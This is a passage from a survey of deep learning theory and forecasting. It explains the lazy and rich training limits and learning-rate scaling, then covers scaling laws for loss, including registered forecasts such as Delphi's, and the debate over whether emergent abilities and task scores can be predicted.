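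Researchers call this the lazy limit. The weights move so little that the output is a linear function of their changes, and the features, meaning the patterns that the hidden neurons detect, stay as they were at the start. A fixed function called the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), measures how much a training step on the example x′ changes the output for x. With squared error, and with y′ as the correct answer for x′, training then follows

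df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, x′) · [f(x′) − y′]

with a sum over the training examples. This is a linear equation that mathematicians can solve exactly, so they can work out the whole course of training in advance. The price is realism. Ordinary networks do change their features, and Simon and colleagues note that the lazy theory often overestimates how much data they need.

Dividing by N instead of √N gives the rich limit. Each neuron has to move by about 1 to change the output by about 1, so the features change. The mean-field equation for the population of neurons applies in this limit.

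The same contrast appears in finite networks. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three neurons. With a small multiplier on the output, the 200 neurons grew and gathered around the three directions that mattered. With a multiplier 300 times larger, they barely moved, although the loss still fell.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

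The rich limit shows how the learning rate should change with width. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up n weighted inputs. While the weights are random, the sum grows like √n, so the starting weights should shrink like 1/√n. The corrections made in training are correlated with the inputs, so they push the sum in the same direction and their effect grows like n. Optimisers such as Adam, a common choice for language models, move every weight by about the same amount per step, so their learning rate for hidden layers should shrink like 1/n. If the best hidden-layer learning rate is 0.004 for a model with 256 neurons per layer, a model with 8,192 should use 0.000125. The input and output layers have their own rules.

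Greg Yang and colleagues worked out such rules for networks of any depth, under the name maximal update parameterisation. They showed that at infinite width, every scaling that neither blows up nor becomes trivial either keeps the features frozen during training or lets them change. In 2022 they tested transformers of several widths. The best learning rate fell as the model got wider under the usual scaling, but stayed nearly constant under the new rules. They also tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took about 7% as much compute as training it.

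This is a prediction about a large network from a small one, although it concerns a training setting and not the finished model's output. The theory behind it is incomplete because, as Simon and colleagues point out, it describes networks of infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the best settings stabilise at practical widths. Later work suggests that a few summary statistics of the network's matrices settle early and largely determine the best learning rate.

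### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a single theory, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with the physics of moving bodies. They cite five lines of evidence.

| Line of evidence | An example |
|---|---|
| Some simplified networks can be solved exactly | A deep network without nonlinear steps learns the strongest patterns in its data first, then the weaker ones |
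| Limits make complicated networks simpler | The lazy and rich limits of infinite width |
| Simple formulas fit some summary measurements | The 2/η threshold, and scaling laws for the loss |
| The effects of training settings can be separated | Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size, and halving the number of steps, gives nearly the same path |
| Different systems behave alike | Image generators with different designs make nearly identical pictures from the same random noise |

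A few of the laws in the third line concern a network's internal states. In a classifier near the end of training, the final hidden activations for each class cluster around that class's average, and the averages are equally spaced. With three classes, they lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. But according to the paper, most summary measurements follow no simple, general law, or at least don't appear to until someone plots them against the right quantity. The known laws are therefore a selected group, and a new statistic of a network may well follow no simple law.

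The evidence in the last line is also not fully settled. Several studies found that networks trained on different data, and even on images and text, develop more similar internal representations as they improve. Simon and colleagues acknowledge recent work showing that this finding depends crucially on how similarity is measured.

Much of the programme depends on the Discretization Hypothesis, the idea that a finite network approximates an infinite one much as the grid in a weather model approximates the continuous atmosphere. A finer grid gives a closer approximation. A smaller network needs less data, time, memory and computation but typically performs worse. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

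The hypothesis is hard to refute because a critic who finds a benefit of small size must also show that no adjustment to a larger network could reproduce it. Simon and colleagues admit that the hypothesis is not yet precise. It also does not specify which infinite network a real one approximates. For example, engineers can scale down each layer's contribution in proportion to the depth or to its square root, and transformers approach qualitatively different solutions in the two cases. A network that becomes infinitely wide while its dataset stays fixed can fit the data perfectly, so theorists cannot use it to study how performance improves with size. They have to let the data and the network grow together, and the answer may depend on the ratio between them.

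### Objections

Many people who work with language models care about what a model does, such as whether it follows instructions or gives dangerous advice, and learning rates and curvature seem remote from this. Simon and colleagues agree that their theory is too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself. They compare it to physics, research on a model's internal mechanisms to biology, and research on its capabilities and personality to psychology, and they expect all three to be necessary. This division of labour is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show that findings at one level will help predict behaviour at another, since physics has never given psychologists a way to predict what a particular person will say.

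Another objection is that the solvable networks are primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues reply that they expect extending the theory to language models to take a long time, and that "local theories" of small pieces can be useful in the meantime. Their examples include rules for scaling learning rates, new optimisers, and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.

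*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the field has mostly explained facts that people already knew. The reviewer sees the rules for scaling training settings as the main exception, but says that toy models are enough to derive even those. Deep learning engineers also told the reviewer that the academic theory had not been useful for language models. The complaint about known facts is fair for much of the work on sharpness, where the experiments came before the explanation. The point about toy models is weaker, because the goal of looking for simple laws is to find short derivations that give the right answer.

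The review's most serious criticism is that even if learning mechanics achieves everything its supporters hope for, it will not show which algorithm a given network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. The reply about local theories does not answer this criticism.

Three days later, the reviewer partly relented in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*. The reviewer had since read that the learning-rate rules grew out of years of mean-field research, and had been wrong to assume they were one person's isolated success. The reviewer credits that research with steady progress and with predictions that experiments have confirmed, but still considers it "far from established" that any theory will explain why trained networks do well on new data or which features they learn.

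The answer probably depends partly on the data. In a 2016 experiment, networks learned to fit training images with random labels, from which they could learn nothing that would help them label new images. The same kinds of network do well on new images when the labels are real, so any explanation of their success must take the training data into account. Simon and colleagues include a theory of data in their programme, but *Thoughts on learning mechanics* reports not having found a satisfying one yet.

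A commenter on the review points out that almost any large collection of molecules can behave like a gas, whatever the details, but the stress at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on the particular piece. Average loss seems more like gas pressure, while a model's response to one unusual prompt may be more like the breaking stress.

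## How well do small models predict the loss of large ones?

A language model's average loss on new text falls smoothly as the model gets larger and trains on more data. Researchers can therefore measure the start of the curve on small models and extend it to predict the loss of a large one. Several teams have published such predictions before the large model finished training, and the best were within 1% of the measured loss.

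### The formula and how to fit it

A scaling law for loss usually has the form

L = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. E is the irreducible loss, or floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. The remainder, A · C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its overall size, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls.

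Using ten thousand times the compute leaves 63% of the reducible loss if the exponent α is 0.05, and 66% if it is 0.045. A 10% error in the exponent therefore changes the loss forecast only slightly, but it greatly changes the estimate of how much compute is needed to reach a given loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute if α is 0.05, and about five million times if it is 0.045.

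To fit the formula, researchers train a series of small models and choose the E, A and α that bring the curve closest to the measured losses. If they knew E, they could subtract it from the losses and fit a straight line, because the logarithm of the reducible loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the compute. Usually they have to infer E from a slight bend in the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that an error in the exponent matters more the further the forecast goes beyond the small runs, and that estimating E adds uncertainty. It recommends leaving some of the small runs out of the fit and using them to test the curve.

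Leaving out the floor makes forecasts too optimistic. Suppose the floor is 1.8 and the reducible loss starts at 1.2 and halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. The total loss goes from 3.0 to 2.4, then to 2.1. A curve without a floor, fitted to the first two values, falls by 20% each time and so predicts 1.92 instead of 2.1. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) found this error in forecasts for Pythia, a public series of language models. Without a floor, the forecast for the 12-billion-weight model was 0.50 nats too low (nats are the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Adding a floor cut the average error on larger models from 22% to 6% for one version of the series, and from 22% to 10% for the other.

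### Kaplan, Hoffmann and GPT-4

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made these laws famous in 2020. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), they found that loss fell as a power of each of three quantities: compute (with exponent 0.050), the number of weights (0.076) and the amount of data (0.095). The shape of the network, such as its depth, mattered little. They advised using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.5 times the weights and 1.8 times the data.

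In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the analysis with larger models and more careful training. They concluded that weights and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. By that standard, GPT-3 and other large models of the time had trained on too little data. Their formula, often called the Chinchilla form after the model they trained, separates the number of weights N from the number of training tokens D:

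L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Pearce and Song later traced much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team using small models and leaving the weights that encode tokens out of its count. These weights make up a large share of a small model, so omitting them distorted the apparent relation between size and compute. Kaplan's team then carried the distortion over to large models by extrapolating.

In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began, without using any results from that run. The forecast came from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI described it as highly accurate but published neither the fitted values nor the amount of compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

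### Forecasts made in advance

Open projects have since published forecasts that others can check. Marin, a project that develops language models in public, trained a series called Delphi and registered a forecast for the largest model, which has 25 billion weights. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and needed 1/300 of the compute used to train that model. At Kaplan's exponent, a 300-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 25%, so a forecast of no change would have been about a third too high. Registration matters because several reasonable curves usually fit the small runs, and a forecaster who already knows the result can pick the one that matches it.

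Marin then preregistered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion weights, of which only 16 billion are active for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the run achieved a lower loss than predicted. A lower loss is a better result, but the difference still counts as a forecasting error.

The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to 136 combinations of model size and compute for networks trained on particle-physics data. The team then trained five more models, using up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. The law's predictions of their loss were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

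The prediction was less accurate for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that routes its predictions through concepts people can read. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla form only to small models and predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for the large one. The measured loss was 2.72, which is 0.11 nats higher. A fit without a floor predicted 2.25. The 2.61 prediction is weaker evidence than a forecast registered before the run.

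An error of 0.11 nats is only 4% of the loss, but lowering the loss by 4% would take about 1.8 times the compute, even at the rate at which it fell across the small runs. The fit's estimate of the floor was also very imprecise, at 1.94 with a 90% interval from 0.14 to 2.47. A forecast can be fairly good even when its parameters are poorly known, because a floor that is too low can be offset by a reducible loss that falls too slowly.

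Madsen and colleagues also forecast four measures of how interpretable the model would be. Three of the forecasts were close to the measured values. The fourth measure is the overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts, where lower is better. A formula based on compute alone predicted 2.16, one based on weights and tokens predicted 0.62, and the measured value was 1.55. The paper highlights the first comparison, in which the model did better than expected, but the second formula's error was larger and in the opposite direction. A quantity can therefore be hard to extrapolate even if, like loss, it is an average over many inputs.

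### What has to stay the same

A scaling law forecasts a large model's loss on the assumption that the model has the same architecture, data mixture and training recipe as the small ones. The recipe is a fixed rule for choosing settings such as the learning rate, whose best value changes with model size. Delphi, for example, has a rule that turns any compute budget into a full set of settings. If the rule works less well for larger models, their loss will lie above the predicted curve.

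Steerling only partly met these conditions. The small models were trained on ordinary web text, while the large one was also trained on synthetic questions and answers, academic papers, code and mathematics. The lowest achievable loss depends on the kind of text, so some of the 0.11 nats may come from the change of data.

Researchers can allow for such a change by including properties of the data in the formula. *InfoLaw* (2026) adds terms for data quality and for how often the model sees the same text again. Its predictions for mixtures and model sizes not used in the fit, up to 7 billion weights, had an average error of 0.15% and a maximum error of 0.96%. The Chinchilla formula has no such terms and implies that adding weights always helps, although a large network that trains repeatedly on a small dataset can get worse on new text.

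Some forecasts fail even when nothing obvious has changed. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) found that the Chinchilla form predicted too high a loss at the largest size tested, about 1.1 billion weights. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Li and colleagues, which found that published scaling laws were hard to reproduce and that those based on small models were unreliable. The successful forecasts described above may therefore be more accurate than average, since they come from teams that tuned their small runs for forecasting.

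A large run can also go wrong in ways that the small runs never did. When Marin trained a 32-billion-weight model, it reused data and settings that had worked with 8 billion weights. The loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps, and the team had to change the model partway through. The Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the loss returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens of this change. The loss shifted again near the end of training because of the algorithm that shuffled the data. Scaling laws have no term for the shuffling algorithm, so anyone who forecasts with them has to assume that it works.

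### Whole training curves

The Chinchilla form also describes the loss during training. For a given amount of compute, the best split between weights and tokens is the one where moving a little compute from one to the other makes no difference. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so 1% more weights means about 1% fewer tokens. The gain and the cost are equal when

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The two parts of the reducible loss therefore end up in the same ratio, r = α/β, in every model that follows this rule. After a fraction x of the training, the model has seen xD tokens, and

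reducible loss so far / final reducible loss = (1 + r·x^(−β)) / (1 + r)

The expression no longer depends on N, so models of every size should follow the same curve. For example, if α and β are both 0.3, every model's reducible loss after a tenth of its training is about 1.5 times its final value.

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports this collapse onto one curve in transformers trained on chess games and on small images turned into tokens. When the learning rate fell to zero over the run, the curves matched even more closely. For much of the training, the rescaled curves of different models differed less than the original curves of one model trained with different random seeds. Dividing by a run's own final loss cancels much of the random variation that affects the whole run, and a falling learning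 rate adds less new randomness towards the end.

The collapse is a sensitive test of whether a recipe scales properly. When Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate for networks of different widths instead of adjusting it, the smaller networks reached almost the same final losses as before, but their loss curves no longer matched. A team could look for such a mismatch before paying for a large run.

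Qiu and colleagues also used a simple model of training noise to calculate the loss under a new learning-rate schedule from a run with a constant rate. A single constant, 0.21, worked for several schedules, model sizes and training lengths. But they chose the constant to fit these curves, and the calculation needs the amount of noise under the new schedule, so it is closer to a compact description than a forecast. All the transformers had about 10 to 80 million weights, and the collapse may not be as tight in models a thousand times larger.

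### Reinforcement learning

After learning to predict text, many models go through reinforcement learning. They attempt problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It can't exceed 1, so a curve that levels off is a natural choice. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used

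R = R₀ + (R₁ − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, R₁ the ceiling, M the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B the steepness. If R₀ is 0.2, R₁ is 0.6, M is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 2, the pass rate reaches 0.40 after 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.52 after 10,000 and about 0.58 after 20,000.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-weight model, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and extended the curve to 45,000. Both extrapolations predict the later part of a run from its beginning rather than a large model from small ones. They cover factors of two to three, compared with 300 for Delphi. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Repeating the run three times showed that the estimated ceiling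 was uncertain by about 0.02.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In an early version, using 32-bit arithmetic in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In the final recipe, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model, so the effects of training choices, like those of components, aren't additive. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings, so comparing short runs can favour the wrong method.

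Other researchers have fitted a straight line to pass rate against the logarithm of compute, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports long, steady gains of this kind. This is compatible with Khatri's curve, which is nearly straight in the middle, but the ceiling is hard to estimate from data in that part. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both formulas accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the observed data on average. Their forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning, so a close fit to past results is weak evidence that a forecast for the next doubling will be accurate.

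### Why a power law?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the power law. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of them.

One explanation for the small exponents is that the data vary in many ways. Suppose the examples lie on a surface with d dimensions and the network fills the gaps between them. With D examples, the gaps shrink as D^(−1/d). If the error is proportional to the gap and d is 20, the error falls as D^(−0.05), so ten thousand times as much data leaves 63% of the error.

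Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills in order from the most common to the rarest. If the kth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.05), then after the model has learned the first n skills, the loss from the rest is proportional to about n^(−0.05). The total loss falls smoothly even if the model learns each skill suddenly.

Liu and colleagues offered superposition in 2025 as an explanation for power-law scaling. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. For random directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. If interference dominates the loss, the loss follows a power law in width even when the features in the data follow no power law.

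These mechanisms could all operate at once. Superposition concerns the size of the network, while the other two can apply to size or data. Each can produce a straight line on a graph, so we can't use the line to tell them apart. A better test is to calculate the exponent from a separate measurement.

Cagnetta and colleagues did this for the effect of data, using two properties of the text. Words become less related the further apart they are, and the strength of the relation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). Seeing more of the preceding text also makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^(−γ). With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can detect a relation only if it is stronger than the noise, so the furthest usable distance is

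n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

Putting this distance into n^(−γ) gives

reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For a collection of simple children's stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so the exponent should be 0.185. With a hundred times the data, the model would be able to use text about 14 times further back, and 43% of the reducible loss would remain. For Wikipedia articles, the calculated exponent was 0.141. Both exponents were consistent with the measured curves over most of the range tested, although the margin of error for Wikipedia was fairly wide (±0.025).

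This is stronger evidence than another good fit, because Cagnetta and colleagues did not use the slope of the learning curve to choose the exponent. The calculation still depends on neural networks, because counting every possible passage is infeasible and they had to estimate γ from trained models. Different kinds of model gave similar values, however. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the text within its usable distance, which they expect to fail for shallow networks. It predicts only the slope, so a forecaster would still need small runs to find A and E. The tests covered relations across a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once.

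### Does a fitted curve explain anything?

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with the early laws of physics, such as Kepler's and Boyle's. Robert Boyle found in the seventeenth century that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, long before anyone could derive this from the motion of molecules. His law still explained something, because people could use it to predict what would happen if they changed the volume. A fitted scaling law can similarly be used to predict how loss changes with compute. It can explain why one model in a family has a lower loss than another, but not why the exponent has the value it does.

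Knowing why a law holds also helps predict where it will fail. Boyle's law fails at high pressure because molecules take up space, and nobody could have learned this from measurements at low pressure. Cagnetta's theory implies that the gains from more data should slow as the usable distance approaches the longest passage the model can process. A forecaster who has only the fitted curve would not predict this slowdown.

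## Why are particular abilities harder to predict than loss?

A model's score on a particular task depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. The scoring method can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump, and two training runs that reach about the same loss can end up with different abilities. Some forecasts of task scores have still come within two percentage points of the actual result, but many tasks show no trend to extrapolate.

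### From loss to a score

Multiple-choice tests are the simplest place to see where predictability goes. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the marking of individual questions step by step, using five families of models and twelve well-known tests. The calculation has four stages:

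1. Find the loss on the correct answer, −log p(correct).
2. Convert it to a probability, p(correct), out of everything the model could have written.
3. Divide by the total probability of the answers on offer, which gives the correct answer's share.
4. Give the model 1 if the correct answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

At each stage, they measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with training compute. On a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage converted the loss to a probability, which didn't change the correlations because they were based on rankings and the conversion keeps the same order. At the third stage, only 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75, and the fourth stage lowered the correlations again. The other tests showed similar patterns.

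The drop at the third stage occurs because the score also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-way question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the three wrong answers, it gets the question right, but if it puts all 0.6 on one of them, it gets the question wrong. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that loss would not be enough to predict the score.

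A model's score on a multiple-choice question can even fall when the probability it gives the correct answer rises. For example, a small model might give 0.02 to the correct answer and 0.01 to each wrong one, with the rest of its probability on text that isn't among the choices. A larger model might give 0.04 to the correct answer but 0.05 to one of the wrong ones. The correct answer is now twice as probable but is no longer the most probable choice, so the score falls from 1 to 0. In the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together with more compute, presumably because larger models are better at recognising what an answer looks like. But for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude.

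Averaging over a whole test helps less than one might expect. Moving some probability from one wrong answer to another doesn't change the score unless one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer, so the fluctuations don't cancel as random errors would. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer to each question separately. They found some regularity that might make this possible, but left open whether anyone can do it accurately.

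### Long answers

When a model has to write out its answer, the marking often requires every token to be right. If each token has a probability p of being right, independently of the others, then an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability pⁿ. For an answer of 30 tokens this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
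| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and errors are independent. Raising the accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the expected number of mistakes but barely changes the share of perfect answers. A further rise to 0.99 increases that share from 4% to 74%.

A sharp curve like this can still be predictable, since anyone who could forecast the first column could calculate the third, but the calculation magnifies errors. The probability that a model samples one particular 30-token answer is exactly exp(−30 × its average loss on those tokens), whether or not the tokens are independent. If a forecast underestimated the loss by 0.11 nats per token, the size of the error for Steerling-8B, the predicted probability of a perfect answer would be e^3.3, or about 27, times too high.

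### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As models grow, the score stays near the level of guessing and then rises well above it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until they reached 13 billion weights. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The paper concludes that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

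Flat results across smaller models can mislead experts about larger ones. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when it saw one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design but 540 billion weights, later scored well above chance. A larger model was therefore enough, although nothing in the results up to 175 billion weights indicated this.

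Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the sharp jumps come from how the answers are marked. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under either the exact match just described or a multiple-choice mark of 1 or 0. When they re-marked the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by counting how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right, the models improved smoothly with size.

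"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also tested the small models on more questions and found that they got some right. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so a short test can make a weak ability look absent. To show that a measure can create a jump by itself, the paper used strict marking to produce what looked like emergence in image networks, where it had apparently not been reported before.

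The reply is convincing about arithmetic, but it does not show how to predict when a score will rise. Wei and colleagues had already considered lack of partial credit as an explanation. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss improved even while the scores stayed flat, but they could not tell from the loss at what model size the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that lack of partial credit can't be the whole explanation, because some of the jumps occur on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to reward.

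For multiple-choice tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Jumps in the scores of LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappeared when they used it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. For example, suppose a test has four choices per question and each is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on the first choice has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each choice a quarter has 0.75, even though neither model uses the question to choose its probabilities. The 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues supports part of this objection, since it found that the Brier score tracked compute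 far less closely than the probability of the correct answer did.

A smoother measure also may not capture what a user needs. Someone who wants a model to add up an invoice needs the right total, and a count of wrong digits is useful mainly as a warning that the next larger model may get the total right.

### Different abilities from different seeds

Most graphs in this dispute show a single training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers, varying only the random seed among models of the same size. For one task, they trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. As the models got larger, the chance of landing in the high cluster rose gradually.

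This can make gradual progress look like a jump. Suppose a training run has a 10% chance of success at a small size, 50% at a medium size and 90% at a large one, and that successful runs score 95% and failed runs 5%. The average over many runs rises from 14% to 50% to 86%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has an 81% chance of seeing the score jump once from 5% to 95% and stay there. Another researcher with different seeds might see the jump at a different size.

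The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes smoothly, so the scoring method does not explain them. They did find one real threshold, since no model below a certain width or depth could handle the longer sums. Above it, some seeds succeeded at much smaller sizes than most did, so a single run would often have overestimated the size the task requires.

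Training dozens of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it by retraining part of an existing model. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mix. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required form. With 10%, some failed in this way and the rest scored at least as well as guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing level or above. A model three times as large consistently reached that level with the 10% mix.

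Training runs of a larger model can differ more in ability than runs of a smaller one. In a grammar task where the training examples fitted both the correct rule and a simpler wrong one, the scores of three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each had learned one of the two rules and applied it consistently. By contrast, the training losses of 80 language models with different seeds formed a single smooth cluster. A forecaster could therefore predict the next run's loss closely but give only a probability that it will have a particular ability.

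Seeds also affect when an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied saved copies of Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. One test was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. The models that succeeded learned it at different points in training, with larger models learning it earlier on average.

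In each case Baherwani and colleagues examined, the probability of the right token jumped when several attention heads learned which tokens to attend to, such as the previous one. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads just after the jump and patched them into a copy of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The experiment is good evidence about what changed, though it used single prompts and small models. It doesn't provide a forecast, because the patterns have to come from a model that already has the ability.

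### How often do trends in task scores hold?

Many researchers now predict scores from loss instead of from model size. Two models with the same loss tend to have similar scores, even if one is larger and the other has seen more text. The usual formula is

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

where y is the score on the task, x is the loss on text kept out of training, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study that had used such formulas and examined its 46 tasks one by one. Only 18, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the other 28, the scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or had no visible trend.

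The 39% comes from one study's tasks and models, so it may not apply to others. It also measures how often a formula closely fits existing results, which is easier than predicting new ones. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods of measuring and fitting could make more tasks predictable.

Lourie and colleagues found that a trend on one task can depend on choices that seem harmless. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their loss on some common text, and no choice is obviously right. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, one training collection looked better than another when the common text was web pages, but worse when it was computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in the other,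 which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

The relation between loss and ability seems much steadier when the training text stays the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that it then holds across changes in model size, training settings, architecture and how the text is split into tokens. This fits the results of Lourie and colleagues, who found several of their reversals when comparing models trained on different text. It is also plausible, because a model can reach the same average loss by being good at code and poor at conversation or the other way round.

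### Forecasts that worked

If general loss is an unreliable guide to a task, a forecaster can measure loss on the task itself. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models with between 190 million and 1.3 billion weights, using the same design and mix of text as two much larger models. They first fitted the Chinchilla form to the small models' loss on the correct answers to each test. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve that turns this loss into accuracy:

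accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss on the correct answers, and a, b, k and L₀ are fitted separately for each test. The value of k is negative, so accuracy rises as the loss falls.

The two large models had 7 and 13 billion weights, and the small models together used about 1% as much compute. On four of the eight tests, including MMLU, the predicted accuracy of both large models was within two percentage points of the true value. The average error over all eight tests was 3.8 points for one model and 4.2 for the other. Predicting accuracy directly from the number of weights and tokens gave average errors of more than 30 points.

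Errors in the two steps can also offset each other. In a wider analysis that included some noisier tests, the forecast of the 7-billion-weight model's loss on a set of yes-or-no questions was 11.4% off, but the final forecast of its accuracy was only 1.8% off. Given the true loss, the S-curve's forecast of accuracy would have been 4.3% off. Checking only the final number would therefore have made the method seem better than it was. Bhagia and colleagues also compared several versions of their method by their errors on these same large models, so a new model would be a harder test.

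Another approach uses models that other people have already trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other skills. The scores were so strongly correlated that three weighted combinations of them captured about 97% of the variation between models, and a single measure of general ability captured nearly 80%. Within a family, this general measure rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they gained from the same compute.

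Ruan and colleagues then predicted harder tasks from these combinations, again with an S-shaped curve:

log(y / (1 − y)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

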